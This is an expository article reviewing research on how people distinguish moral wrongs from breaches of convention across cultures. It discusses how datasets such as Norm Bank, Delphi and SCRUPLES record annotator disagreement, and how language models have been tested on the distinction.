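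Shweder later proposed that people make moral judgements using three "codes". The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and justice, and corresponds closely to what Turiel calls morality. The ethics of community deals with duty, respect and one's role, and the ethics of divinity deals with purity and pollution. Shweder thought all three exist in many cultures but that Western societies rely mostly on the ethics of autonomy.

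### Three cities and two classes

Haidt and colleagues tried to settle the matter with stories that were offensive but harmless, and checked whether participants agreed that nobody was hurt. They interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre in the south and much poorer Recife in the north-east. In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. The others are about a broken promise to a dying mother, a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret, and a man who has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking and eating it.

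Interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way". They also described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad. The table gives the average percentage of the five stories to which adults gave each answer:

| Group | Wrong at all | Should be stopped or punished | One country's custom is bad |
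|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, higher class | 63% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 78% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 59% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 85% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 40% | 19% | 14% |

Social class made far more difference than city. In the last column, the lower-class groups average about 43 points higher than the higher-class groups, while the largest gap between two cities is about 10 points. Haidt later wrote that variation was much greater between social classes within a nation than between Brazil and the United States.

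The class groups differed in several ways. The higher-class adults were all university students. The lower-class adults were people from a night school in Recife, domestic and manual workers in Porto Alegre, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia. In Philadelphia the higher-class group was white and the lower-class group was black, but the gap between classes was also large in Porto Alegre, where everyone in the sample was white. Education could explain much of the gap.

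Beliefs about harm explain less, since participants named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm of any kind. Haidt and colleagues also analysed only the answers of people who said that a story was harmless and that seeing the act would bother them. Lower-class Philadelphians still condemned the foreign custom in 60% of these cases, compared with 10% for the students. In the groups that moralised the stories, feeling bothered predicted judgements better than seeing harm did. These results are hard to reconcile with Turiel's reply to Shweder, at least if the questions identify moral judgements.

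Judith Smetana and other colleagues of Turiel object that people think breaches of convention deserve punishment too, so asking about punishment cannot separate moral rules from conventional ones. Haidt's own figures support this. In his plainly conventional case, a boy wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform. 60% of adults wanted the boy stopped or punished, though only 17% condemned the custom in other countries. The study also had no question about authority, which is half of the standard task.

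The question about foreign customs also has a problem. Haidt and colleagues used it on an obvious moral case, in which a girl hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing. Only 67% of the Philadelphia students and 50% of the Recife students said that a country where people often do this has a bad custom. Some of the others were probably reluctant to criticise foreigners, since they can hardly have thought the pushing was a matter of etiquette. In each city, the share who condemned the custom was at least 20 percentage points higher in the lower-class group, so part of the class gap on the flag and the dog probably reflects a greater readiness to judge other countries rather than a wider idea of morality.

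The first column of the table doesn't depend on any of this, because it records only whether people called the acts wrong. A dataset of crowd-sourced judgements records roughly the same thing. Haidt's team recruited the two Philadelphia groups in the same part of the city, one on a university walkway and the other in the poor neighbourhood around it. Taking the five stories together, majority votes in the two groups would give opposite verdicts.

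### Asking about harm and authority in Mongolia

Researchers in Turiel's tradition have since tested many other cultures and religious groups, and their results support his predictions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly used tame schoolyard examples and never asked participants whether anyone was harmed. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, combined stories like Haidt's with questions much closer to Turiel's. They gave 266 students in Ulan Bator two stories each. They asked students who thought an act was wrong whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted said it wasn't, and whether it would still be wrong if the person lived in a country where everyone accepted it. They also asked these students whether the act hurt anyone or was unfair to anyone.

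| Act | Called it wrong | Still wrong on both further questions | Of these, saw neither harm nor unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | 41 of 43 | 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Cleaning a toilet with the Mongolian flag | 40 of 42 | 34 | 14 of 30 |
| Eating one's own dog after a car killed it | 37 of 47 | 25 | 3 of 23 |
| Relieving oneself in a Buddhist temple | 35 of 47 | 29 | 3 of 28 |
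| Eating noodles with one's hands at school | 27 of 41 | 18 | 13 of 17 |
| Addressing a professor with the informal "you" | 35 of 41 | 23 | 6 of 23 |

(The last column has smaller totals because some students skipped the questions about harm and unfairness.)

This study is weaker evidence against Turiel than the encyclopedia suggests. The encyclopedia treats it as a challenge because many students gave the moral pattern for acts they considered harmless. But nearly everyone who moralised eating the dog or defiling the temple thought that it hurt someone or was unfair to someone, as Turiel would predict. The flag is a better counterexample, but Berniūnas and colleagues warn that some students misread the question about other countries. They seem to have imagined a Mongolian abroad still using the Mongolian flag.

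Turiel would call the remaining case, eating noodles by hand, a plain matter of convention. Thirteen of the 41 students saw no harm or unfairness in it but thought it was wrong wherever it happened and whatever a trusted authority said. This result is open to some doubt, because an authority who says that an act isn't wrong has not changed any rule. A student could regard the rule as a convention and still think the authority was mistaken about it. The safest conclusion is that most of these students judged roughly as Turiel would expect, but a sizeable minority did not.

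### The Chinese word for "immoral"

All these studies avoid asking people directly whether an act is immoral. Dataset designers are less careful, and the obvious way to extend an English dataset to another language is to translate its questions. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) shows how translating such questions can go wrong.

The usual Chinese translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*, and the two words match by normal standards of translation. Dictionaries and official documents support this translation. When the researchers asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and the other wrote a variant of it. Another 31 students all preferred *bu daode* to a word closer to "evil".

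The researchers then gave students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Beijing a list of 26 acts to classify as immoral, as "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or as not wrong at all. In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Canadians and Australians. For killing a person, the figures were 42% and 81%. The other 58% in Beijing all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", perhaps because they thought of murder as a crime, too extreme to be a question of good character.

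In a further study, American and mainland Chinese participants also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Among the Americans, the share who called an act immoral correlated strongly with how harmful it was rated (0.92). Among the Chinese, that share correlated only weakly with harmfulness (0.27) but strongly with how uncivilised the act was rated (0.83). Yet the two groups largely agreed on which acts were harmful (0.80). Turiel's reply to Shweder therefore doesn't work here, since different beliefs about harm cannot explain much of the difference in how the groups used the word "immoral".

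Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for a better Chinese translation of "immoral". They asked some people to list immoral acts and others to list uncultured ones. The ten most common answers to each question shared seven acts in Chinese but only one, stealing, in American English. Killing was the Americans' most common example of immorality, but only one Chinese participant mentioned it. Dranseika and colleagues also tried the Chinese words for "unethical" and "illegal" and concluded that neither is an adequate translation of "immoral".

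The word does not fully explain the difference either, because students in Hong Kong answered the same Chinese question as those in Beijing, and their answers fell between the Beijing and Western ones. Buchtel and colleagues attribute the Hong Kong result to the city's mixed heritage, and link the mainland pattern to Confucian ethics, which treats everyday courtesy as the way to develop a good character.

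Chinese people seem to differ from Americans in how they think about acts such as spitting, not only in using a broader word. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019), in *Beyond the Moral Domain*, avoided that word. They asked 566 people, mostly students, in the north-eastern city of Shenyang whether various acts were wrong, and whether they would still be wrong if society's common view were that they weren't, or in a country where everyone accepted them. For spitting, 87% said yes to all three questions, compared with 72% for cheating in an exam and 58% for hitting with a ruler. *Moralization East and West*, which compared Chinese people with Americans and Lithuanians, found that only the Chinese strongly moralised uncultured behaviour on criteria of this kind.

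Chinese participants still seem to distinguish morality from convention. Only 39% gave the full moral pattern for breaking a dress code, and 5% for wearing revealing clothes. Harm and fairness may also matter. Participants rated how far each act "disregards the interests of others and is unfair" from 1 to 7, and spitting averaged 5.7, about the same as cheating in an exam. A defender of Turiel could say that they moralise spitting because they think it wrongs other people. Across all the stories, however, how uncultured an act seemed was the best predictor of the moral pattern, ahead of harm and unfairness.

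The form of the question also matters. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 398 people in Britain, Spain and China about littering, jumping a queue and damaging street furniture. All three groups found the acts equally uncivil, but Chinese participants rated the person responsible as more immoral, at 5.96 on a seven-point scale against 5.56 for the British. The difference is real but small, and the British score is well above the midpoint. Participants could not answer "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", and without that option British people seem quite willing to call a litterer immoral. Some of the much larger gap over spitting may therefore come from the choice of answers.

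A careful translation of "Is this immoral?" is therefore not enough when collecting labels in several languages. Asking speakers of each language for examples, as Dranseika and colleagues did, would reveal differences in meaning before labelling starts. Separate questions about whether an act is harmful, whether permission matters, and whether the judgement holds in other places would avoid the word "immoral". Asking people to explain some of their answers also helps, which is how researchers discovered the misreading of the flag question in Mongolia.

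### Whose judgements the labels record

Jiang and colleagues describe Norm Bank's annotators as mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The closest of Haidt's six groups is the white students in Philadelphia, who condemned the fewest harmless acts. The match is rough, since crowdworkers are not students at an elite university, but it makes the designers' defence of crowd-sourcing look overconfident. They cite research showing that people's philosophical intuitions are "surprisingly stable across demographic groups", yet Haidt found a large gap between social classes in judgements of harmless offences.

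A population's labels determine which acts a model treats as wrong. Suppose that a dataset has annotators from several groups, that group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the labels for every situation, and that nobody records who belongs to which group. The training target for a situation $s$ is then the weighted average

$$p(\text{negative} \mid s) = \sum_g w_g \, p(\text{negative} \mid s, g)$$

Suppose 95% of the labels for a widow eating fish come from Americans who see nothing wrong with it, and 5% come from people in Bhubaneswar who all condemn it. The training target, which is the share of labels that condemn the act, is then 0.05, and the model will classify the act as acceptable. Recruiting more Indian annotators would raise the target, but at 50% the model would only learn that people are evenly split, which is true in neither place. To learn both views, the model needs examples that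 mention the place or the annotator's community.

The same labels determine which wrongs count as moral. A designer might respond to Delphi's critics by keeping only the acts that most annotators call immoral. This filter would keep killing and remove spitting if it used the Canadian and Australian students' answers, but would do the reverse if it used the Beijing answers.

Cultures also differ on which acts are obligatory and which are optional. Haidt and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Joan Miller and others in which North Americans regarded helping friends and strangers as a personal choice in a variety of situations, while almost all the Indian participants saw it as a moral obligation. On Delphi's three-way label, a refusal to help would be classed as discretionary based on the North Americans' answers and as negative based on the Indian participants' answers.

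Delphi has some knowledge of other cultures. It calls greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it calls eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues present this as a case where the model wrongly applies its default judgement, and they say it is less well aligned with non-English-speaking countries in general.

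Changing the answer to "it's rude" would correct the error about what people disapprove of, which is all a tourist who wants to avoid giving offence needs. A left-handed guest in Delhi might also want to know whether the host can waive the rule. That depends on whether the host sees it as table manners or as a matter of purity that no host can set aside. Indian annotators could say which it is, unlike an American annotator who has read about the custom. They may not all agree, though, since *Moral lives across cultures* emphasises that people also criticise and resist the norms of their own culture.

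Comparisons of a language model's moral verdicts in different languages face the same difficulty as surveys of people. Judging by the answers of Buchtel's participants, a model that had learned the words *bu daode* and "immoral" well would call spitting *bu daode* in Chinese but deny in English that it is immoral. These answers need not mean that the model has a different morality for each language. A fairer comparison would leave out such words, as the Shenyang study did, and name the country where the act takes place, because a question in English may come from Chicago or Bhubaneswar.

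## What disagreement among annotators shows

People from the same country and social class also disagree about everyday acts. Dataset designers who want one answer per act usually take a majority vote among several annotators. The most common answer becomes the gold label, which counts as correct in training and testing.

Jiang and colleagues used votes mainly to test Delphi. For example, three workers judged whether each of 1,000 sampled verdicts was plausible, and the majority decided. Much of the training data involved no vote, because usually only one worker rated the act in a Social Chemistry rule. A single rating can't show whether other people would have disagreed.

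Small votes are also unreliable when opinion is divided. Suppose that 60% of the population would call an act wrong. The probability that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators call it wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

The gold label would therefore be the minority view in nearly a third of cases. Hiring more annotators solves this problem, but even an exact count of people's opinions leaves out their reasons.

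### Two acts that split six to four

Suppose ten annotators judge two acts, eating a steak at a friend's dinner party and wearing jeans to a funeral. Four object to the steak because they think killing animals for food is wrong. Four object to the jeans because they come from towns where mourners wear black, while the other six come from towns where mourners wear what they like.

| | Eating a steak at a dinner party | Wearing jeans to a funeral |
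|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 4 | 4 |
| "Not wrong" | 6 | 6 |
| Gold label | not wrong | not wrong |
| Still wrong if the host or the family says it's fine | 4 | 0 |

The first three rows are the same for both acts, so neither the gold label nor the full vote count separates a moral dispute from a difference in customs. The answers about authority independence in the last row do separate the two. These numbers are invented, and real answers would be messier, as they were in the experiments on spanking and on eating noodles by hand.

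Annotators would probably also agree about the jeans if the scenario named the town, but specifying where the dinner party takes place would not persuade the vegetarians.

Neither step would separate moral objections from prudential ones, such as "steak is bad for the heart", so annotators would still have to say whom the act affects.

### Why annotators disagree

Dataset designers traditionally treated disagreement as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels in Arabic, describes how this view became less accepted. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguity in the item rather than annotators' mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. People will probably also disagree about moral and conventional questions, such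 as how to behave at a funeral.

There are at least six possible sources of disagreement about an act, and different evidence would reveal each:

| Source | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A worker clicks "okay" for hitting a stranger | The worker gives a different answer when asked again |
| Ambiguous wording | "Taking a friend's coat" could mean stealing it or hanging it up | People agree once the sentence is clearer |
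| Different facts assumed | "Leaving the dog in the car", on a hot day or a cold one | People agree once the description includes the weather |
| Different customs | Wearing jeans to a funeral | People agree once the description names the place, and permission removes the objection |
| Taste | Painting a house purple | People still disagree, but say that nobody has to be mistaken |
| Moral conflict | Eating meat | People still disagree, and the objectors say that permission makes no difference |

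Moral conflict is the hardest of these explanations to establish, because part of the evidence for it is that the others have failed. A sceptic can always suggest one more fact about which the two sides might be making different assumptions. Sousa and colleagues found such assumptions behind some of the apparent relativism about the knife stabbing. The test for taste can also misclassify a moral relativist's objections. Still, most of these checks take little work, and a designer could run them on a sample of the acts that divide annotators most.

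Annotators can also disagree about one act for several reasons at once. Of the four who object to eating a steak, one might be thinking of animals, one of the climate and one of cholesterol, and the fourth might have clicked the wrong button.

### Asking the same people again

Error is the easiest source of disagreement to measure, because a person who answered carelessly will often answer differently the next time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone can save five lives by sacrificing one. They asked the same people again six to eight days later, changing the characters' names so that the stories were less likely to be recognised. In 14% of cases, people switched sides of the scale, for example from thinking that the person should sacrifice the one to thinking that they should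 not. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

At that rate, one or two of ten annotators would change sides within a week, enough to overturn a six-to-four majority. Such dilemmas are unusually hard, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that answers to them were about as stable as answers to other moral questionnaires.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. In each question, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, participants saw six pairs of patients twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis of that study covered 52 people.

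Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

On the most divisive pair of patients, 53% of choices went to one and 47% to the other. If participants had chosen at random with those odds, they would have given their own usual answer about 60% of the time, but they did so 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from lasting differences between people rather than from error.

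The remaining instability doesn't look like carelessness either. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their apparent priorities gave them little reason to prefer one patient over the other. A designer who discarded inconsistent annotators would therefore lose some who were thinking hard about a close case.

It is unclear whether stability distinguishes moral judgements from others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticises a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, whereas someone who changes their mind about capital punishment overnight is expected to explain why. But this is a difference in what people expect of each other, which may not match how they behave. Many people dislike purple houses all their lives, and someone can be just as consistent about funeral clothes. Neither study included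 breaches of convention, so neither can show whether moral answers are more stable than conventional ones.

### SCRUPLES and the best attainable score

SCRUPLES, the dataset that supplied Delphi's abandoned comparison mode, keeps the vote counts rather than only the winning verdict. Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" and 626,714 verdicts from its users. Each verdict blames the author, the other person, everyone or nobody, or asks for more information. Half the stories have at least eight verdicts. The dataset counts only direct replies to the author, which makes the verdicts more independent of each other.

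It is unfair to expect a model to match the gold label every time on such data. In the calculation above, a system given the exact split of opinion in the population would pick "wrong" and still miss the gold label in 32% of cases, because five annotators are a small sample. Lourie and colleagues generalise this by using the votes on all the stories to estimate how opinion is probably distributed on each one, then calculating the score of an ideal system given those distributions.

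They applied the method to the stories and to a second collection, in which paid workers chose the less ethical of two briefly described acts. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give each possible answer equal weight, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common answer.

| | Reddit stories | Pairs of short acts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-performing model (2020) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.80 |
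| Estimated best attainable | 0.71 | 0.85 |

People score well below the ceiling on the stories, probably because they know their own opinions better than the community's. The ceiling is much lower for the stories than for the pairs, so a score of 0.7 would be excellent on the stories but mediocre on the pairs.

The estimate accounts for how much people disagree but not why, so the steak and the jeans would have the same ceiling. High agreement doesn't show what kind of judgement people are making either. In one story, a friend thought the author was rude to shut the door on a salesman. All seven voters blamed the salesman, so they were unanimous about a question of manners. In one pair, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

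Lourie and colleagues also separate two things that models usually confuse. A prediction of 50% can mean that the model has no idea what people think, or that it is confident they are evenly divided. Their modified model gives a positive number for each answer, say $\alpha_1$ for "wrong" and $\alpha_2$ for "not wrong". It predicts that the share of people answering "wrong" is

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}$$

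and the sum $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ measures its confidence. The values (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but with the first pair any split is equally likely, while the second makes a lopsided one very unlikely. For the steak and the jeans, an ideal model could give (40, 60) both times. It would be sure that opinion splits four to six, and would still carry no information about the reason.

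Training on all the votes usually predicted the distribution of opinion better than training on the majority answer, though the gains were small. The average penalty, calculated much as in Delphi's training formula, fell from 1.043 to 1.027 on the stories and from 0.578 to 0.570 on the pairs.

When preparing the pairs, Lourie and colleagues screened workers with software that scores people's reliability by how much they agree with others. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove careful ones with unusual moral views, which works against the aim of recording disagreement.

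### Delphi's certain and ambiguous cases

Jiang and colleagues took some account of disagreement when they tested Delphi-Hybrid, the version of Delphi with hand-written moral rules. They collected morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi and had five annotators judge each one. They put queries on which all five agreed into a "certain" subset and the rest into an "ambiguous" one, but gave the queries in both subsets a majority label. Delphi-Hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's across all the hard queries, but 2.0% lower on ordinary Norm Bank examples.

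Dividing the queries this way is sensible because a mistake about a unanimous case is usually more worrying than a mistake about a divided one. But five people can easily agree by chance. If 80% of the population condemns an act, five random annotators will be unanimous about a third of the time ($0.8^5 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.33$). The ambiguous subset can contain anything from a single misread question to a serious moral dispute.

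Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing models on ambiguous cases, though Jiang and colleagues defend it as a good way to find the model that best reflects average human judgement, especially in such cases. When three annotators say "wrong" and two say "not wrong", a model gets full marks for answering "wrong" and none for answering "not wrong", with no credit for predicting that people would be divided.

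They also merged "positive" and "discretionary" for this test, because the boundary between the two is not always clear. Merging them is reasonable for measuring whether a model condemns the right acts, but it hides one sort of disagreement. If some annotators think helping a stranger is admirable and others think it is merely optional, the test counts them as agreeing.

### The people behind the labels

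Whether annotators disagree about a custom depends on where they come from. The 2021 Delphi paper collects what the makers of Norm Bank's sources reported about their workers:

| Source | White | Women | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 55% | 94% had spent at least ten years in the US; 44% had a bachelor's degree |
| Social Bias Frames | 82% | 55% | average age 36 |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 49% | 98.5% lived in the US; 53% had at least a bachelor's degree |
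| ETHICS | not reported | not reported | |

Social Chemistry's workers varied more by class than by race, with 47% calling themselves middle class and 41% working class. Given the class gap that Haidt and colleagues found in Philadelphia, class could explain some of the disagreement about harmless offences. Jiang and colleagues give no information on religion or politics for any source, although either could explain a dispute about coffee or a flag.

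Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, an average of about 2,100 rules per worker. One person's habits can therefore affect thousands of training examples. A worker who writes "it's wrong" where others would write "it's rude" noticeably changes Delphi's vocabulary.

Morality is especially hard to separate from convention when the annotators all come from one culture. Ten Americans might all condemn an outfit that nobody in another country would notice, and their votes would look the same as ten votes against hitting a stranger. Adding annotators from other countries would split the vote on the outfit and probably not the vote on hitting. But it would also split the vote on eating beef, which many Hindus consider a serious moral matter, so even a worldwide pool would need to be asked the question about permission.

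### Alternatives to the majority vote

Giving some annotators more weight than others is a modest improvement. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) does this for tweets and Reddit comments that trained annotators had labelled by moral foundation, such as care or loyalty. Its statistical model jointly estimates each text's true label and each annotator's reliability. Roughly, annotators who usually match the estimated labels get more weight, and the labels are then re-estimated with the new weights.

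This works well when there is a truth to find and some annotators are careless, but it suits moral disputes badly. If vegetarians are a consistent minority, such a model will tend to treat their answers about meat as errors, with more confidence the more consistent they are.

Another approach predicts the whole distribution, as SCRUPLES does. The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, score such predictions. One measure adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. If a model predicts 70% "not wrong" and 30% "wrong" for the steak, and the true shares are 60% and 40%, its error is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The true shares for the jeans are also 60% and 40%, so a model that predicts those shares for both cases gets a perfect score without distinguishing the two disputes.

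The tasks also score predictions of each annotator's answer. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) shows how much can be gained by predicting individual answers. It uses about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral foundations, marking each foundation as a virtue, a vice or absent. The simpler of its models gives each annotator three numbers, one per answer, and adds them to the scores that a shared language model assigns to the tweet. Someone who often sees harm gets a higher number for that answer. A larger model learns separate weights for each annotator, so annotators can also differ in which features of a tweet they respond to.

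On a 100-point version of the score used for SCRUPLES, the larger model raised the average from 62.6 to 72.8:

| Foundation | Same prediction for everyone | Separate prediction for each annotator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |

Much of what looked like noise was therefore predictable from who was answering. Care and fairness are close to what Turiel counts as morality, while he would treat many rules about authority and purity as conventions. Annotators agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness. Together with the pattern of gains, this may suggest that personal differences matter most when the rules are conventional.

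The labels can't support that conclusion, because they record which values a tweet expresses and not whether an act is wrong. A tweet that condemns insulting a judge may get the authority label whether or not its writer thinks the insult would be fine if the judge permitted it. The gain for loyalty is also barely larger than the gain for care. When Ren and colleagues replaced the simpler model's learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the model performed about as well. Much of its improvement may therefore come from some annotators using a label more freely than others, which need not reflect a different moral outlook.

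Predicting individuals' answers also has a practical drawback. When Ren and colleagues averaged the larger model's 23 predictions into one answer per tweet, the results matched the combined labels less closely than an ordinary model's answers did. They attribute this partly to having to predict people's answers about topics those people had never labelled. Such a model would not help a chatbot that has to give every user the same answer.

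*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests a compromise that groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. The method needs only anonymous annotator IDs, and pooling similar people helps when some of them labelled few examples. The groups might correspond to towns with different customs in the jeans case, and to vegetarians and meat eaters in the steak case. The method would find two groups in both cases, and a researcher would have to look at their other answers to guess what divides them.

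An annotator's other answers are evidence of their reasons. If the people who condemn steak also condemn fur and leather, they are probably concerned about animals. But two people can give the same verdicts on every act for different reasons. One mourner objects to jeans at a funeral because the family expects black, and another because they think casual clothes insult the dead, whatever the family wants. Predicting each annotator's verdicts better estimates how likely that person is to object, but the labels still don't record why. None of these methods can recover the moral/conventional distinction from verdicts alone.

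The same methods would work with better labels. Suppose each annotator who objects also says whether permission would change their mind. The possible answers are then "not wrong", "wrong unless allowed" and "wrong even if allowed". The ten annotators' answers are distributed (6, 0, 4) for the steak and (6, 4, 0) for the jeans. A model that predicts distributions could learn this difference without a change to its design.

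## Tests of whether trained models draw the distinction

A model trained on verdicts without reasons may still distinguish moral wrongs from bad manners, because it has also learned from text in which people explain their objections. Delphi's free-text answers are the first place to look for evidence of this.

### Delphi's choice of words

The 2021 Delphi paper reports that the model called killing a bear to please a child "wrong", throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". These words fit moral, prudential and conventional objections well, although a metal ball can endanger bystanders as well as the thrower. Delphi's vocabulary seems to partly reflect the distinction, but the model also called mowing with a stolen mower "rude".

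Counting would be more informative than a few chosen examples. Suppose that Delphi used "rude" for 60% of breaches of convention and 10% of moral wrongs, in a test with equal numbers of both. An act that it called rude would then be a breach of convention with probability

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1}\approx 0.86$$

That would help anyone sorting Delphi's verdicts, but it wouldn't show what the model's use of "rude" depends on. People often use "rude" when talking about food, guests and noise, and a model could reproduce that habit without tracking whether a host's permission matters.

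One could test whether Delphi's answers depend only on the topic by changing the circumstances and keeping the topic the same. For example, one could ask it about throwing a meatball in a food fight that the host organised, and about killing a bear, with a park ranger's permission, to please a child. If the answer changed from "rude" to "okay" for the meatball but stayed "wrong" for the bear, and many such pairs showed the same pattern, Delphi's answers would depend on more than the topic.

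### Questionnaires for Delphi

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) made an early attempt to find out what principles Delphi had learned. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, they gave it three psychological questionnaires through its public website. The first measures how much weight a person gives to Shweder's codes of autonomy, community and divinity, the second covers the five moral foundations, and the third measures agreement with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good. People answer on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi's label has only three values, so they turned each of the 44 statements in the first questionnaire into ten prompts and counted how many of the answers supported the statement.

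Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy, then divinity, then community. Among the moral foundations, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty scored lowest. Delphi agreed with every scenario about treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but with none in which someone did harm for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues had expected Delphi's answers to resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans, and they mostly did.

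The first questionnaire includes the statement that an action is right if it is socially accepted, which is close to Turiel's question about permission. A prompt based on it reads "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong", and a model that treated every rule as a convention should agree. But the researchers added up the answers for each code, so the scores don't show how a model answered this prompt. Even if they did, a model could reject the general principle and still treat assault and wearing pyjamas alike in practice.

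Delphi's answers also closely followed the wording of the statements. In initial tests, it agreed with all the concrete statements in the moral foundations questionnaire and disagreed with almost all their direct negations. To find any difference between the foundations, the researchers had to write milder denials, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history."

Fraser and colleagues also criticise an example from the Delphi paper, in which the model rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. This doesn't show whether Delphi's judgements are utilitarian, because someone who thinks both acts are wrong would still say that killing four people is worse. Similarly, the question "Is it wrong to hit a stranger?" doesn't test whether a model draws the moral/conventional distinction, because the model would answer yes either way.

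### Turiel's questions for language models

No published study appears to have tested a current language model with Turiel's questions about whether an act would still be wrong if it were permitted or done somewhere else. A few studies are similar enough that they could be mistaken for such a test.

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, converted twelve classic experiments from child psychology into text for LaMDA, a Google language model. LaMDA did best on social and moral understanding, averaging 4.33 out of 5. But those tasks only tested whether LaMDA preferred a character who helps to one who hinders, and whether it offered help when someone needed it. None of them involved a rule, so the high score doesn't show whether LaMDA could tell moral rules from conventional ones.

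In the study's pilot tests, LaMDA cited the published papers behind the experiments, so the researchers changed the names, objects and invented words. Turiel's examples are at least as well known as those experiments, so a model asked about hitting or about wearing pyjamas to school could reproduce the textbook answer.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues used five moral and five conventional items from a 2012 study of prison inmates. The moral items include a robbery at gunpoint and an attack on a pizza delivery boy. The conventional items include eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and wearing "a ripped t-shirt and shorts" to one's mother's funeral (PsyPost, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*). GPT-4 and 68 students explained in a few sentences why each act was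 or wasn't wrong. Then 286 American adults compared GPT-4's answers with the best of the students' answers, at first without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They generally preferred GPT-4's answers.

Aharoni and colleagues add that GPT-4 could make the typical distinction between moral and conventional breaches, but that criminal psychopaths can too. They give no figures for this, and their design could support only a limited claim because it included a version of Turiel's last question, about reasons, but left out the two about permission and other places. GPT-4 objected to the robbery because it violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". This is a moral reason, but a model can learn which reasons usually accompany which acts without its verdicts depending on those reasons.

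The human answers are also a flawed basis for comparison, because the raters who selected them checked whether each one gave at least one *moral* reason. An answer saying that funeral clothes are only a custom was therefore less likely to be included. The adults' preference for GPT-4 provides little evidence about the distinction, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes that preference to style.

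*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) had models rate both how wrong and how socially appropriate situations were. This improves on asking for a single verdict, because a model can answer the two questions differently. The open-source models gave higher ratings than people did on both questions, while most of the closed models came close to the human ratings. The open-source models may simply have tended to give high numbers, since a model that exaggerates wrongness would be expected to underestimate appropriateness.

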